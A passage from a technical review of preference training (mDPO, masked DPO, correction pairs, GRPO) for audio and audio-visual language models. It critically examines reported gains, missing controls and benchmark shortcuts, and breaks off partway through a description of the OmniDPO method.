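SynPO, LeanPO and RRPO compare two responses to the same recording. mDPO, the image method from the first section, also compares two versions of the input. In October 2026 Cosgrove and colleagues applied it to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, an audio-language model from 2024. They kept all three terms of the loss (ordinary DPO, the conditional term and the anchored term) and replaced the cropped image with distorted sound.

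### Five distortions and one-letter answers

The distortions come from earlier work on contrastive decoding, a way of correcting answers without retraining the model.

- Silence replaces the whole clip.
- Reversal plays the clip backwards.
- Random noise covers the clip, at 2% of its amplitude in the main runs.
- Time masking silences short stretches of the clip. The best setting used three stretches of up to 8% each.
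- Frequency masking removes several random frequency bands.

These distortions remove very different amounts of evidence. Silence removes all of it, while a listener would hardly notice noise at 2%. Reversal changes the order of the sounds but not how long they last.

The questions come from the 2025 edition of DCASE, a yearly challenge in recognising everyday sounds. Yang, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe the three parts in *Multi-Domain Audio Question Answering Toward Acoustic Content Reasoning*. The temporal questions are about the timing and order of sounds in ten-second clips, the complex questions require reasoning or outside knowledge, and the bioacoustics questions are about animal sounds. Cosgrove and colleagues excluded the bioacoustics questions because the recordings were not publicly available, which left about 9,700 questions. They trained on the official training set and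 split the development set equally between validation and testing.

In each preference pair, the chosen response is the letter of the correct option, and the rejected response is the letter of a wrong option picked at random. If the correct answer is B, ordinary DPO might compare B with D for the original clip, while the conditional term compares B given the original clip with B given the distorted one. Training used LoRA for five passes over the data, with $\beta=0.2$.

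### Results by distortion

The table's last column covers a separate set of yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs in a clip. These questions had their own training run for each distortion.

| Test accuracy (%), Cosgrove and colleagues | Overall | Temporal | Complex | Sound existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0 | 39.2 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Silence | 66.7 | 43.1 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
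| Reversal | 67.1 | 44.1 | 75.6 | 83.0 |
| Noise | 67.4 | 43.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| Time masking | 66.6 | 39.5 | 76.7 | not reported |
| Frequency masking | 67.3 | 43.4 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Reversal, noise and frequency masking | 70.0 | 43.8 | 80.0 | not reported |

Accuracy on the challenge questions rose by 14 points with the three mixed distortions, and nearly all of the gain came from the complex questions. The five single distortions scored within 0.8 points of one another overall. With about 1,120 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these differences are too small to show that any one distortion is better. If the model learns from the contrast between clean and distorted sound, it is surprising that barely audible noise works as well as silence.

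The mixed run used every training question three times, once with each distortion, so it also made three times as many updates. Its lead of 2.6 points over the best single-distortion run could come from the extra training. A run with one distortion and fifteen passes would be the right comparison.

Reversal raised temporal accuracy the most, by 4.9 points. That is about 15 questions out of roughly 300, and the standard error is nearly three points. The results for time masking show how unstable these scores are. On the validation half, its temporal accuracy ranged from 40.5% to 46.7% depending on the number and width of the gaps. The best of these settings then scored 39.5% on the test half, the lowest of any trained model.

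The baseline scores are also uncertain. Cosgrove and colleagues report the same baseline for both halves of the development set (56.0% overall, 39.2% temporal and 62.3% complex), although the halves contain different questions. All the other temporal scores in the test table fit a set of 304 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 304 gives 39.2%. The test baseline is therefore probably a copy of the validation baseline. Yang and colleagues also report 39.2% for Qwen2-Audio on the temporal questions.

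If so, the true gain could be larger or smaller than 14 points. The silence run scored 71.4% on the validation half and 66.7% on the test half, which suggests the test questions are harder. The untrained model may therefore have scored below 56.0% on them, in which case the method gained more than the table shows.

### The ablation and the missing SFT control

Cosgrove and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time, using silence as the distortion.

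| Loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 56.0 |
| All three terms | 71.4 |
| Without ordinary DPO | 70.4 |
| Without the conditional term | 68.9 |
| Without the anchored term | 64.0 |

The conditional term, the only one that uses distorted sound, adds 2.5 of the 15.4 points gained. The other two terms alone account for the remaining 12.9. By comparison, changing $\beta$ from 0.15 to 0.20 made a difference of 1.7 points. Removing ordinary DPO, the only term that includes a wrong letter, lowered accuracy by just one point.

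The anchored term matters most, and with one-letter answers it is practically SFT. Its gradient is the SFT gradient on the correct letter multiplied by

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,\rho(y_w\mid m_w,q)\big)$$

At $\beta=0.2$ this factor starts at 0.10. If training raises the probability of the correct letter from 40% to nearly 100%, the log-ratio reaches 0.92 and the factor falls only to 0.09. The term therefore trains the model on the correct letter at about a tenth of SFT's usual weight.

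Such a term also makes sense when there are several wrong options. Suppose the correct letter has a probability of 40% and each of three wrong letters has 20%. If training pushes the rejected letter down to 0.2% and the other two wrong letters absorb the difference, the ordinary DPO loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.34, although the model is no more likely to answer correctly. Razin and colleagues observed this kind of shift with one-token answers. The anchored term rewards the model only when the correct letter becomes more probable.

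Cosgrove and colleagues don't report a control trained with SFT on the correct letters. Other challenge entries suggest that such a control would do well. Chung (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Audio Flamingo 2 with LoRA*, fine-tuned a different model on the official questions, with the same LoRA rank of 8, and reached 69.67% on the development set. Without fine-tuning, Audio Flamingo 2 averaged only 45.0% over the three parts. The 69.67% isn't directly comparable with mDPO's score because the development set included the bioacoustics questions. Still, much of mDPO's gain on the challenge questions probably comes from training on correct answers to similar questions.

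### Other systems on the same questions

Two of the top teams in the challenge did far better on the temporal questions. In *Audio Question Answering at the DCASE 2025 Challenge*, He, Yang and colleagues (2025) also started from Qwen2-Audio and reached 60.4% on the temporal questions and 83.3% on the complex ones. In *Parameter-Efficient Tuning of Large Audio-Language Models for DCASE 2025 Challenge Task5*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) reached 62.6% and 80.1%. These scores are for the whole development set, while mDPO's are for half of it.

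Both teams combined SFT with reinforcement learning and used external data, which Cosgrove and colleagues give as a reason for the gap. The external data may not explain all of it. He and colleagues report overall accuracy, including the bioacoustics questions, after each stage:

1. The untrained model scored 48.7%.
2. SFT on external data raised this to 54.8%.
3. GRPO on the official training questions raised it to 77.2%.
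4. GRPO on a set that added 1,000 new temporal questions and 1,000 from another benchmark raised it to 77.7%.

Most of the gain came from the official questions, which Cosgrove and colleagues could also use. But the team doesn't report temporal scores for each stage, and its first stage included temporal questions made from recordings with precise start and end times. External data could therefore have mattered more for timing than for the overall score.

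External data also seems to help with unfamiliar questions. DCASE published results on a separate evaluation set. The best systems from the top two teams, which used external data, averaged about 78% over the three parts of the development set and 73% to 74% on the evaluation set. Chung's system fell from 67.7% to 50.4%, and another system with no external data listed, built on Qwen2-Audio, fell from 68.9% to 49.7%. On the temporal part, Chung's system scored 30.3%, two points below Audio Flamingo 2 without fine-tuning.

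Cosgrove and colleagues trained only on official questions and tested on the development set, so their 70.0% may not carry over to the evaluation set either. They also didn't test the trained model on silent clips, so we can't tell how often it picks the right option from the text alone.

For the 2026 challenge, the DCASE organisers tried to rule out such shortcuts by keeping only questions that depend on the sound. The best of the 36 submissions scored 58.3% on the evaluation set, and the organisers' baseline, the newer Qwen3-Omni, scored 53.2%. Testing mDPO on these questions would give better evidence of whether distorted sound makes a model rely on the recording.

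### Whether a sound is there

The yes-or-no questions are closer to a test of hallucination. Each clip mixes three sounds over a background, and the model answers whether a particular sound occurs in it. Reversal raised accuracy from 55.6% to 83.0%. Cosgrove and colleagues compare this with the 76.7% achieved by Grace, Huo and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding*. (Grace and Wang also worked on the mDPO study.)

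In contrastive decoding, the model computes one set of scores for each token of the answer from the true clip, $z$, and another from a distorted clip, $z^-$. The program combines them as

$$\tilde z=(1+\alpha)\,z-\alpha\,z^-$$

Suppose "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" 1.5 for the true clip, but "yes" scores 1.8 and "no" 0.5 for silence. At $\alpha=1$, the combined scores are 2.2 for "yes" and 2.5 for "no", so the answer changes to "no". The model favoured "yes" whatever the input, and the subtraction removes that bias. mDPO is meant to train the same contrast into the model, so that it needs to process only the true clip when it answers.

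mDPO's gain of 27.4 points looks too large. Grace and colleagues tested the same untrained model on these questions with what appears to be the same prompt, which asks for exactly one word, and measured 67.9%. Cosgrove and colleagues' baseline of 55.6% is closer to the 56.9% that the model scored without the one-word instruction. The scoring may explain the difference. Grace and colleagues took the model's highest-scoring token as its answer, while Cosgrove and colleagues required the generated text to match the correct answer exactly. If the untrained model often wrote a full sentence, learning to answer in one word would account for part of its improvement. Measured from 67.9%, the gain is about 15 points.

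The contrastive decoding result also involved training. Accuracy was 72.4% with silence as the distorted clip. Grace and colleagues reached 76.7% by training a small network on about 7,500 labelled examples to choose among four distorted versions for each question. mDPO still scored 6.3 points higher, but the two studies may have split the questions differently. The benchmark's clips reuse 1,120 recordings in many combinations. Grace and colleagues kept each combination on one side of the split and limited the overlap of recordings, but Cosgrove and colleagues don't describe their split.

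Reversal is an odd choice of distortion for these questions. A clip with a dog in it still has a dog in it when played backwards, so "yes" remains correct. Treating that answer as rejected is what Ding and colleagues, working on video, call a false rejection. Silence has a similar problem when the correct answer is "no", because the conditional term makes "no" less likely for a silent clip even though it is still correct. Reversed sounds may be harder to recognise, which would make the contrast less misleading. But the simplest reading is that the conditional term contributed little here and most of the gain came from the labels. No ablation on these questions tests this.

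Grace and colleagues tested 105 distortions in contrastive decoding and found that the best one depended heavily on the question. Silence was the best single choice for Qwen2-Audio on questions about whether a sound was present, while reversal was best for questions about order. They also tried choosing the distortion that changed the model's output most, an approach similar to the weighting in PaMi-VDPO. This tended to select extreme noise and pitch shifts, and it helped only slightly, if at all. A large change in the output may only mean that the distorted clip is unlike any natural recording.

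A model can also score higher on sound existence by answering "no" more often. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, used silence as the contrast and picked the absent sounds in three ways. In each set, the correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions. When they picked sounds at random, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 76.2%, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 82.6% to 59.6%. When they picked the sounds most common in the dataset, accuracy stayed at about 50%. When they picked sounds that often accompany those in the clip, accuracy went from 46.9% to 46.0%, slightly worse than guessing.

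So removing the bias towards "yes" didn't help where the language prior is most misleading. Cosgrove and colleagues don't report how often their trained model says "yes", or how it performs on absent sounds that would be plausible in the scene.

### Why order and duration are hard

The small temporal gain fits a diagnosis from June 2026. For *A Closer Look at Failure Modes in Temporal Understanding*, Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind *VideoPASTA*, wrote 1,657 multiple-choice questions about which of four sounds starts first, ends last or lasts longest. The recordings have annotated start and end times, and the correct sound starts earlier, ends later or lasts longer than the others by at least a second.

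They tested four models with the sound, with silence, with a short written caption instead of the sound, and with both sound and caption. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three kinds of question. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Accuracy (%), Kulkarni and colleagues | Silence | Sound | Caption | Sound and caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 30.5 | 30.5 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 24.0 | 59.2 | 57.6 | 66.3 |
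| Audio Flamingo 3 | 25.0 | 58.4 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 24.1 | 52.2 | 64.8 | 62.9 |

Two of the four models scored higher when given a caption without timestamps than when given the recording, and adding the recording to the caption lowered their scores. Only Kimi-Audio gained much from having both. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that models make little use of sound when text is available.

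The captions may help for the simpler reason that they let a model rule out sounds that aren't in the clip. When a clip contained fewer than four different sounds, the wrong options included sounds from elsewhere. If only two of the options occur in the clip, a model that knows which two can guess correctly half the time. A model therefore doesn't need much understanding of time, from a caption or from sound, to score between 50% and 67%.

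Qwen2-Audio's scores with sound and with silence are identical to two decimal places on all three kinds of question, and so are its scores with and without sound when it has the caption. Kulkarni and colleagues don't explain this. Either the model made no use of the recordings or a fault in the test kept them from reaching it. In other studies, which use contrastive decoding, replacing the clip with silence changes Qwen2-Audio's answers, so a fault seems more likely.

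Other evidence does suggest that Qwen2-Audio is poor at judging order. On the yes-or-no questions about order in Grace and colleagues' tests, it scored 51.2%, about chance, and contrasting with reversed sound raised this only to 53.5%. The same contrast raised Audio Flamingo 3's score from 74.7% to 81.4%. Reversal may help only a model that can already judge order to some extent, in which case Qwen2-Audio was a poor choice for testing reversal with mDPO.

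Kulkarni and colleagues also tested whether models pay too little attention to sound or attend to the wrong parts of it. Attention weights determine how much each input vector contributes to the next step, and each weight is proportional to the exponential of the vector's attention score. One intervention raised the scores of all audio vectors. The other multiplied them by a constant, which changes how attention is spread across the clip. If two moments have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. Doubling the scores increases the ratio to 7.4, and multiplying them by 0.2 reduces it to 1.2.

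Multiplying the scores corrected more of the models' wrong answers. For Audio Flamingo 3, doubling the scores corrected 20.5%, compared with 15.8% for the best version of the other intervention. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, multiplying them by 0.2 corrected 20.1%, compared with 10.1% for the best version of the other intervention. Kulkarni and colleagues infer that where a model attends within the clip matters more than how much attention the clip gets.

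That inference needs some caution. The intervention meant to raise attention to all the sound also multiplies positive scores, by up to 1.5, so for Audio Flamingo 3 it does much the same thing as multiplication. DeSTA2.5-Audio is better evidence, because it improved most when attention was flatter. The correction rates are also low, given that replacing every wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would correct a third of them. Multiplication lowered accuracy in five of six cases when applied throughout the network. Applying it only at the best layer raised average accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%, but that layer seems to have been chosen using the same questions.

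If attention within the clip is part of the problem, contrasting sound with silence is a poor remedy, because a model can satisfy that contrast by detecting whether there is any sound. Reversing the clip is better suited to questions about order. But a siren that lasts longer than a dog's bark still does when the clip runs backwards, so for questions about duration, reversal is again a false rejection. The conditional term might work better with a clip in which the two sounds had swapped places or lengths, as CounterVid changes the order of events in generated videos. Cosgrove and colleagues don't separate order from duration in their results.

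*Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* (2026) gave Qwen3-Omni a separate model that locates each sound in time. Accuracy on the temporal questions in the DCASE 2025 development set rose from 57.8% to 71.3%. It rose by 32 points on questions about duration and by 29 points on questions about start and end times. Counting improved only modestly. So did order, because Qwen3-Omni was already fairly good at it.

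Even without this tool, Qwen3-Omni scored 57.8%, compared with 44.1% for Qwen2-Audio after mDPO. The large gains on duration suggest that the language model can compare times once it has them, and that the hard part is extracting them from sound. Preference training on letters gives the model no start or end times to learn from.

### Preference pairs from a model's own mistakes

Cosgrove and colleagues picked the rejected letters at random, so many were probably answers the model would seldom give. *From Oracle to Noisy Context* (2026) instead trains a speech recognition model on its own mistakes. The model receives earlier text as context, and errors in that text can cause new ones. After SFT with faulty context, the paper took the utterances that the model still got wrong and used the correct transcript as the chosen response and the model's own transcript as the rejected one. It then trained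 a separate set of LoRA weights on these pairs with ordinary DPO. Both transcripts in a pair have the same sound and context.

The same idea would be easy to apply to multiple-choice questions. The rejected letter could be the wrong option with the highest probability under the model, so that each pair targets an error the model is likely to make. For models that also receive video, *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) uses swapped soundtracks to reduce hallucinated sounds.

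## DPO in speech assistants and audio reasoning models

Cosgrove and colleagues applied preference training to a finished model, but in larger audio systems it is usually one of several training stages. *A Survey of Audio Reasoning in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT, often on examples with written reasoning, typically comes first, followed by preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. DPO's contribution is harder to measure in these systems because the other stages also change the model.

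### Step-Audio-AQAA: preferences over text tokens only

StepFun, a Chinese AI company, described a 130-billion-parameter speech assistant in *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025). The model takes a spoken question and answers in text and speech together. It alternates between ten text tokens and fifteen audio tokens until the text runs out, then generates only audio tokens. A separate network turns the audio tokens into sound.

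StepFun first ran DPO on all the tokens and found that the text and speech in some answers no longer matched. The team suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to generate speech, so they removed the audio tokens from the loss. With $A$ as the set of audio tokens, the masked loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{masked}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t:\,y_{w,t}\notin A}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}-\sum_{t:\,y_{l,t}\notin A}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}\Big]\Big)$$

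The sums skip audio tokens, but the model still receives them as context when it predicts the next text token.

The number of audio tokens may explain the problem. A second of speech takes about 42 audio tokens, so a ten-second English answer has more than 400, compared with only about 35 text tokens. Standard DPO sums the log-ratios of all tokens, so most of the margin can come from the audio tokens even when the preference is about the content. StepFun did not test this explanation.

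With the mask, preference pairs can't teach the model how to speak. If two answers use the same words but one sounds cheerful and the other flat, the loss doesn't make the cheerful audio tokens more likely. Tone, speed and emotion therefore depend on SFT. The mask also doesn't fully protect the speech, because the same weights produce text and audio tokens, and the loss no longer keeps the audio tokens near the reference model. A KL term on the audio tokens, like the one RRPO applies to the chosen response, would provide that constraint.

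Masking does less harm if the speech follows the text, and StepFun's tests of different token patterns suggest that the speech does follow it. GPT-4o gave the model's answers an average chat score of 4.03 with the 10:15 pattern, but 1.72 when the model generated only audio tokens. Better text should therefore lead to better spoken answers.

The evidence for the mask itself is only the team's observation. *Step-Audio-AQAA* doesn't measure the mismatch before or after masking, and it doesn't say where the preference pairs came from. DPO also has little weight in the final model, which averages the weights of three versions:

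$$W=\frac{5\,W_{\mathrm{SFT1}}+5\,W_{\mathrm{SFT2}}+W_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{11}$$

DPO started from the first SFT version because the second round of SFT had improved some abilities but weakened others. The averaged model therefore keeps only one eleventh of DPO's change to the weights. DPO's effect on the answers may not shrink in proportion, but no test compares the average with and without the DPO version.

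Human raters preferred the final model to Kimi-Audio and Qwen-Omni in seven of nine categories, all except singing and following instructions about the voice. The seven included control of emotion in speech, which the masked loss doesn't train directly. The models are complete systems from different companies, so the ratings don't show whether DPO helped.

### Long Listening Thoughts: learning to correct a mistake

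Step-Audio-AQAA uses DPO to improve conversation. In *Long Listening Thoughts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) use it to improve the reasoning a model writes before it answers a question about a recording. They started with 338,000 clips of up to 30 seconds from the AF-Think dataset, which supplies a question, an answer and a short piece of correct reasoning for each clip.

1. Specialised models describe each clip in text, covering its events, its acoustic properties and the timing of speech and other sounds.
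2. A language model uses the description to write a harder question.
3. It also writes plausible but wrong reasoning, based on mishearing some detail.
4. A second language model continues the correct or the wrong reasoning after a phrase such as "Let me listen again", and ends with the correct answer.

SFT used 1.16 million examples of correct reasoning, with or without a continuation. DPO then used 60,000 pairs in which the rejected response was always wrong reasoning. The chosen response was short correct reasoning in a third of the pairs, correct reasoning with a continuation in another third, and the rejected reasoning followed by a correction in the rest.

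In one published answer, the trained model first identifies an amusement park ride as a log flume because of the sound of water. It then writes that it should listen more carefully, describes metallic clanking, and changes its answer to a roller coaster. The correction pairs teach this behaviour. Let $u$ be the wrong reasoning, $c$ the correction and $a$ the wrong final answer. Both responses begin with $u$, so its log-ratio cancels:

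$$\rho(u,c\mid x)-\rho(u,a\mid x)=\rho(c\mid x,u)-\rho(a\mid x,u)$$

DPO therefore trains the model to correct the mistake instead of committing to it, without rewarding the mistake. However, Kim and colleagues added an SFT term with a weight of 1. If this term covers the whole chosen response, as such terms usually do, it also makes the wrong opening more likely. The other two kinds of pair have the opposite effect.

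### How GRPO differs from DPO

After DPO, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that several video and audio systems in earlier sections used. For each question, the current model writes a group of $G$ answers. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and compares it with the rest of the group to get its advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

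Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the other answers. A KL penalty limits drift from the reference model.

Suppose three of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

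GRPO is an online method, so its answers always come from the current model, whereas DPO pairs are usually fixed in advance. Kim and colleagues used 8,000 questions from AVQA, a question-answering dataset, with eight answers per question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus for the right format.

### Scores after each stage

MMAU Test-mini and MMAR cover speech, music and other sounds. MMSU concentrates on speech.

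| Accuracy (%), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MMAU Test-mini | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| SFT on AF-Think's short reasoning | 73.9 | 59.9 | 63.7 |
| SFT on the new correct reasoning | 76.3 | 62.2 | 65.0 |
| SFT that also includes corrections | 75.8 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| SFT on correct reasoning, then DPO | 78.2 | 63.7 | 66.0 |
| The same, without correction pairs in DPO | 78.3 | 62.2 | 64.4 |
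| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 78.7 | 64.9 | 65.3 |

DPO adds 1.0 to 1.9 points to SFT's scores. GRPO adds 0.5 on MMAU and 1.2 on MMAR, but loses 0.7 on MMSU. Each score comes from a single run, and MMAU Test-mini and MMAR have only 1,000 questions each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The first row overstates the gain from SFT because it uses previously published scores for the untrained model. When Kim and colleagues tested that model themselves, it scored 74.6% on MMAU and 57.9% on MMAR. Compared with those scores, SFT added 1.7 points on MMAU, slightly less than DPO, and 4.3 points on MMAR.

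The experiment comes fairly close to isolating the effect of DPO. It doesn't include a run that continues SFT on the chosen responses alone, but the model had already trained for five passes on the same kinds of responses as two thirds of them. The remaining third contains corrections, and including corrections in SFT lowered all three scores. Much of the gain therefore probably came from contrasting the chosen responses with wrong reasoning.

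The correction pairs seem essential. When Kim and colleagues replaced them with more of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 60,000, DPO still helped on MMAU, but the MMAR score stayed at its SFT level and the MMSU score fell 0.6 points below its SFT level. The source of the mistakes mattered much less. Wrong reasoning from the untrained model gave almost the same scores as that from the language model, although it was harder to collect. One sampling run over 50,000 questions yielded about 4,100 usable corrections, compared with 31,400 from the language model.

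Kim and colleagues also checked whether reconsidering improves the model's answers. Among 1,132 responses with a phrase such as "Let me listen again", 99 changed from a wrong answer to a right one and 56 from right to wrong. The net gain is 43 answers, close to DPO's total gain of 34 over SFT on the same two benchmarks. But training on wrong openings may sometimes cause the model to make a mistake it would otherwise have avoided, and correcting that mistake would then count as a gain.

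### Better reasoning or better listening?

Tests without audio are less encouraging. On MMAU, the untrained model scored 48.4% without audio, and the model after SFT and DPO scored 58.7%. Training added 10.3 points without audio but only 3.6 with it. Including the audio raised the MMAU score by 26.2 points before training and 19.5 afterwards. On MMAR, the increase from including audio hardly changed, from 23.3 points to 24.4.

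With noise in place of the recordings, the trained model scored 48.9% on MMAU, well below its score with no audio. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the model bases its reasoning on the audio input. They may be right, but the no-audio scores show that much of the improvement on MMAU comes from using the text to choose plausible answers. They did not run these tests after SFT alone, so DPO's contribution to either effect is unknown.

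The pairs contain no altered recordings, and some of the chosen responses describe sounds that aren't in the recording. Twelve annotators listened to a sample of the clips and marked 13% of the short correct reasoning, and 18% to 19% of the reasoning with continuations, as mentioning something inaudible. Most of these marks came from only one of the two annotators who checked each item, so many cases were probably borderline.

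### AudioLens: a thousand of the model's own mistakes

DPO made a larger difference in a system that used far fewer pairs. In *AudioLens*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026; a different group from any Huang et al. cited earlier) trained a model to sort speech recordings into groups. An instruction gives the basis for sorting, such as emotion, background noise or the kind of legal dispute, and the model must decide how many groups there are.

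The main base model was Audio Flamingo 3. SFT used 1,876 examples in which a teacher model had written reasoning that led to the correct grouping. The fine-tuned model then grouped training recordings. Its wrong groupings became the rejected responses, and the correct groupings became the chosen ones. A program discarded answers that left out a recording or used one twice, so the pairs concern the grouping rather than the format. The program also favoured mistakes to which the model gave almost as high a probability as the correct answer, or a higher one, and balanced different kinds of error. This left 1,075 pairs.

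The loss averages the log-ratio over each answer's tokens, then multiplies by a fixed length $L$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta L\Big[\frac{\rho(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\rho(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $L$ is 34, the average answer length, and $\beta$ is 0.5. An answer with more groups takes more tokens. If every token in a rejected answer has a log-ratio of −0.1, the total in ordinary DPO is −3.0 for a 30-token answer and −4.5 for a 45-token one. In the scaled version, it is −3.4 for both. Like SimPO, the scaled version removes the effect of length, but unlike SimPO, it keeps the reference model.

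The loss covers only the final grouping, not the reasoning. As written, the formulas place the grouping directly after the recordings and the instruction. At test time the model reasons first, so DPO may have trained it under slightly different conditions.

The table uses two measures of agreement with the correct grouping. The adjusted Rand index measures how often pairs of recordings are correctly placed together or apart, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is a perfect match. V-measure is high when each group contains recordings from only one correct group and includes all of them.

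| Audio Flamingo 3 | Adjusted Rand index | V-measure |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 34.8 | 65.7 |
| SFT on answers only, then DPO | 37.1 | 67.4 |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.0 | 66.0 |
| SFT with reasoning, then DPO | 44.8 | 73.4 |

DPO adds 8.8 points to the Rand index after SFT with reasoning, but only 2.2 after SFT on answers alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and preference training complement each other. However, the rejected answers came from the model trained with reasoning, so if both DPO runs used the same pairs, only that model learned from its own mistakes.

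The comparison separates the stages more clearly than most work on DPO does, but it doesn't test SFT on the correct groupings from the 1,075 pairs. The full training set has more than 13,000 examples, so DPO may have added examples that were not among the 1,876 used for SFT.

The gain also nearly disappeared with another base model, Qwen2.5-Omni. DPO raised its V-measure by 2.1 points for groupings by background noise and changed it by 0.6 points or less for emotion, number of speakers, gender and linguistic content. This may be because Audio Flamingo 3 could hardly produce a valid grouping before any training, so DPO may still have been making its answers more reliable after SFT.

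### Altered recordings and altered transcripts

An earlier paper, *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, December 2024), used DPO to train a model that transcribes speech with the help of video frames. Its loss combines ordinary DPO on altered transcripts with a term for altered inputs, as mDPO does, but leaves out mDPO's anchored term.

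A program created the altered inputs by covering important words with noise or flipping the video frames. ChatGPT created the altered transcripts by replacing words with similar-sounding ones ("die" for "dye"), imitating errors in transcribing casual speech, or changing words that the video could have helped to recognise.

The control was the SFT model from which preference training started. On instructional videos from How2, preference training with all the alterations reduced the word error rate from 10.5% to 9.3%. The improvements on two other datasets were small, from 15.8% to 15.6% and from 59.9% to 59.2%. Covering words with noise was enough by itself to reach 9.4% on How2, so the other alterations added little there.

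Cropping the frames, mDPO's usual alteration for images, raised the How2 error rate to 12.1%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a crop often leaves the useful information intact. But flipping a frame also preserves most of its information, apart from written words, and it reduced the error rate to 9.7%. Nearly all the evidence for a transcript is in the sound, so changing only the picture risks treating a transcript as rejected when the audio still supports it.

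### When developers choose GRPO

GRPO suits audio questions with a known answer, and several groups have used it instead of DPO to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on them. In a comparison by Kim and colleagues, a version of Omni-R1 trained on AVQA scored 75.8% on MMAU and 61.2% on MMAR, below their own model after SFT alone. Audio-Thinker, which also uses a language model to judge the reasoning, scored 77.7% and 65.3%. It did slightly worse than Kim and colleagues' DPO model on MMAU and better on MMAR, so DPO has no clear advantage over a well-designed reward.

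Kim and colleagues use DPO to prepare a model for GRPO rather than as a substitute for GRPO. This order makes sense because GRPO can reinforce a correction only if the model sometimes writes one, and their SFT model wrote corrections much less often when its training data contained none. DPO can supply written corrections directly. But they never applied GRPO straight after SFT, so their results don't show whether the DPO stage was necessary. They also don't compare DPO and GRPO on the same questions.

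AudioLens could have used GRPO with the Rand index as the reward, since a program can calculate it for any valid grouping. This reward would also distinguish a nearly correct grouping from a poor one, as IoU rewards do for timestamps. DPO takes less compute because the model has to generate the wrong groupings only once.

For a speech assistant like Step-Audio-AQAA, GRPO would need a person or another model to rate every new spoken answer during training, while DPO can reuse ratings that people gave once.

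## Sound and picture together: OmniDPO and ACPO

A model that takes both video and sound as input can use one to make false claims about the other. For example, if a video shows a silent dog in the rain and a user asks about the sounds, the model may mention barking because the dog is visible. Models also make the reverse error, claiming that a dog is visible when it only barks off camera. Researchers call both errors cross-modal hallucination.

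Ordinary videos encourage the first error. Visible dogs often bark, so a model in training can predict the barking from the picture and usually be right. Two methods use DPO to break this habit. OmniDPO (September 2025) adds noise to the video or the sound, while audio-contrastive preference optimisation, or ACPO (April 2026), replaces the soundtrack with one from another clip. (This ACPO is unrelated to the image method in the first section.)

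### How far the picture misleads

Both methods use the benchmark from *AVHBench* (2024). Some of its yes-or-no questions ask whether a sound is present when the picture might wrongly suggest it, and others ask whether something is visible when the sound might wrongly suggest it.

Baid, Xue and Grauman, who developed ACPO in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, tested VideoLLaMA2-7B on these questions. As they added video frames, accuracy on questions about sounds fell from 76.8% to 74.0%. Adding the soundtrack raised accuracy on questions about visible things from 61.5% to 77.2%. They conclude that the picture misleads the model about sound much more than sound misleads it about the picture. The second result only weakly supports this, because the model shouldn't need a soundtrack to tell whether a dog is in the picture. The gain of almost 16 points suggests that the model does badly without a soundtrack,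 whatever the question.

*Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) also found a preference for the picture in most of the multimodal models it compared. The language prior probably contributes too. Once a model has recognised a dog, the word "dog" makes "barks" more likely, so the picture and the prior lead to the same wrong answer.

Poor perception may also be part of the problem. In *AVHBench*, models that received written descriptions of the picture and sound did much better than models that received the recordings.

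### OmniDPO: noise in one channel at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIDPO*, made their preference pairs from MSR-VTT, a collection of short videos, and kept only clips with sound.

1. Qwen2-Audio describes the soundtrack in text.
2. Qwen2.5-VL, which takes no audio input, answers a question about the video with this description in its prompt. This is the chosen response.
3. It answers again without the description. This is the rejected response.
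4. A program makes two altered inputs, one with random noise added to the frames and one with noise added to the sound.

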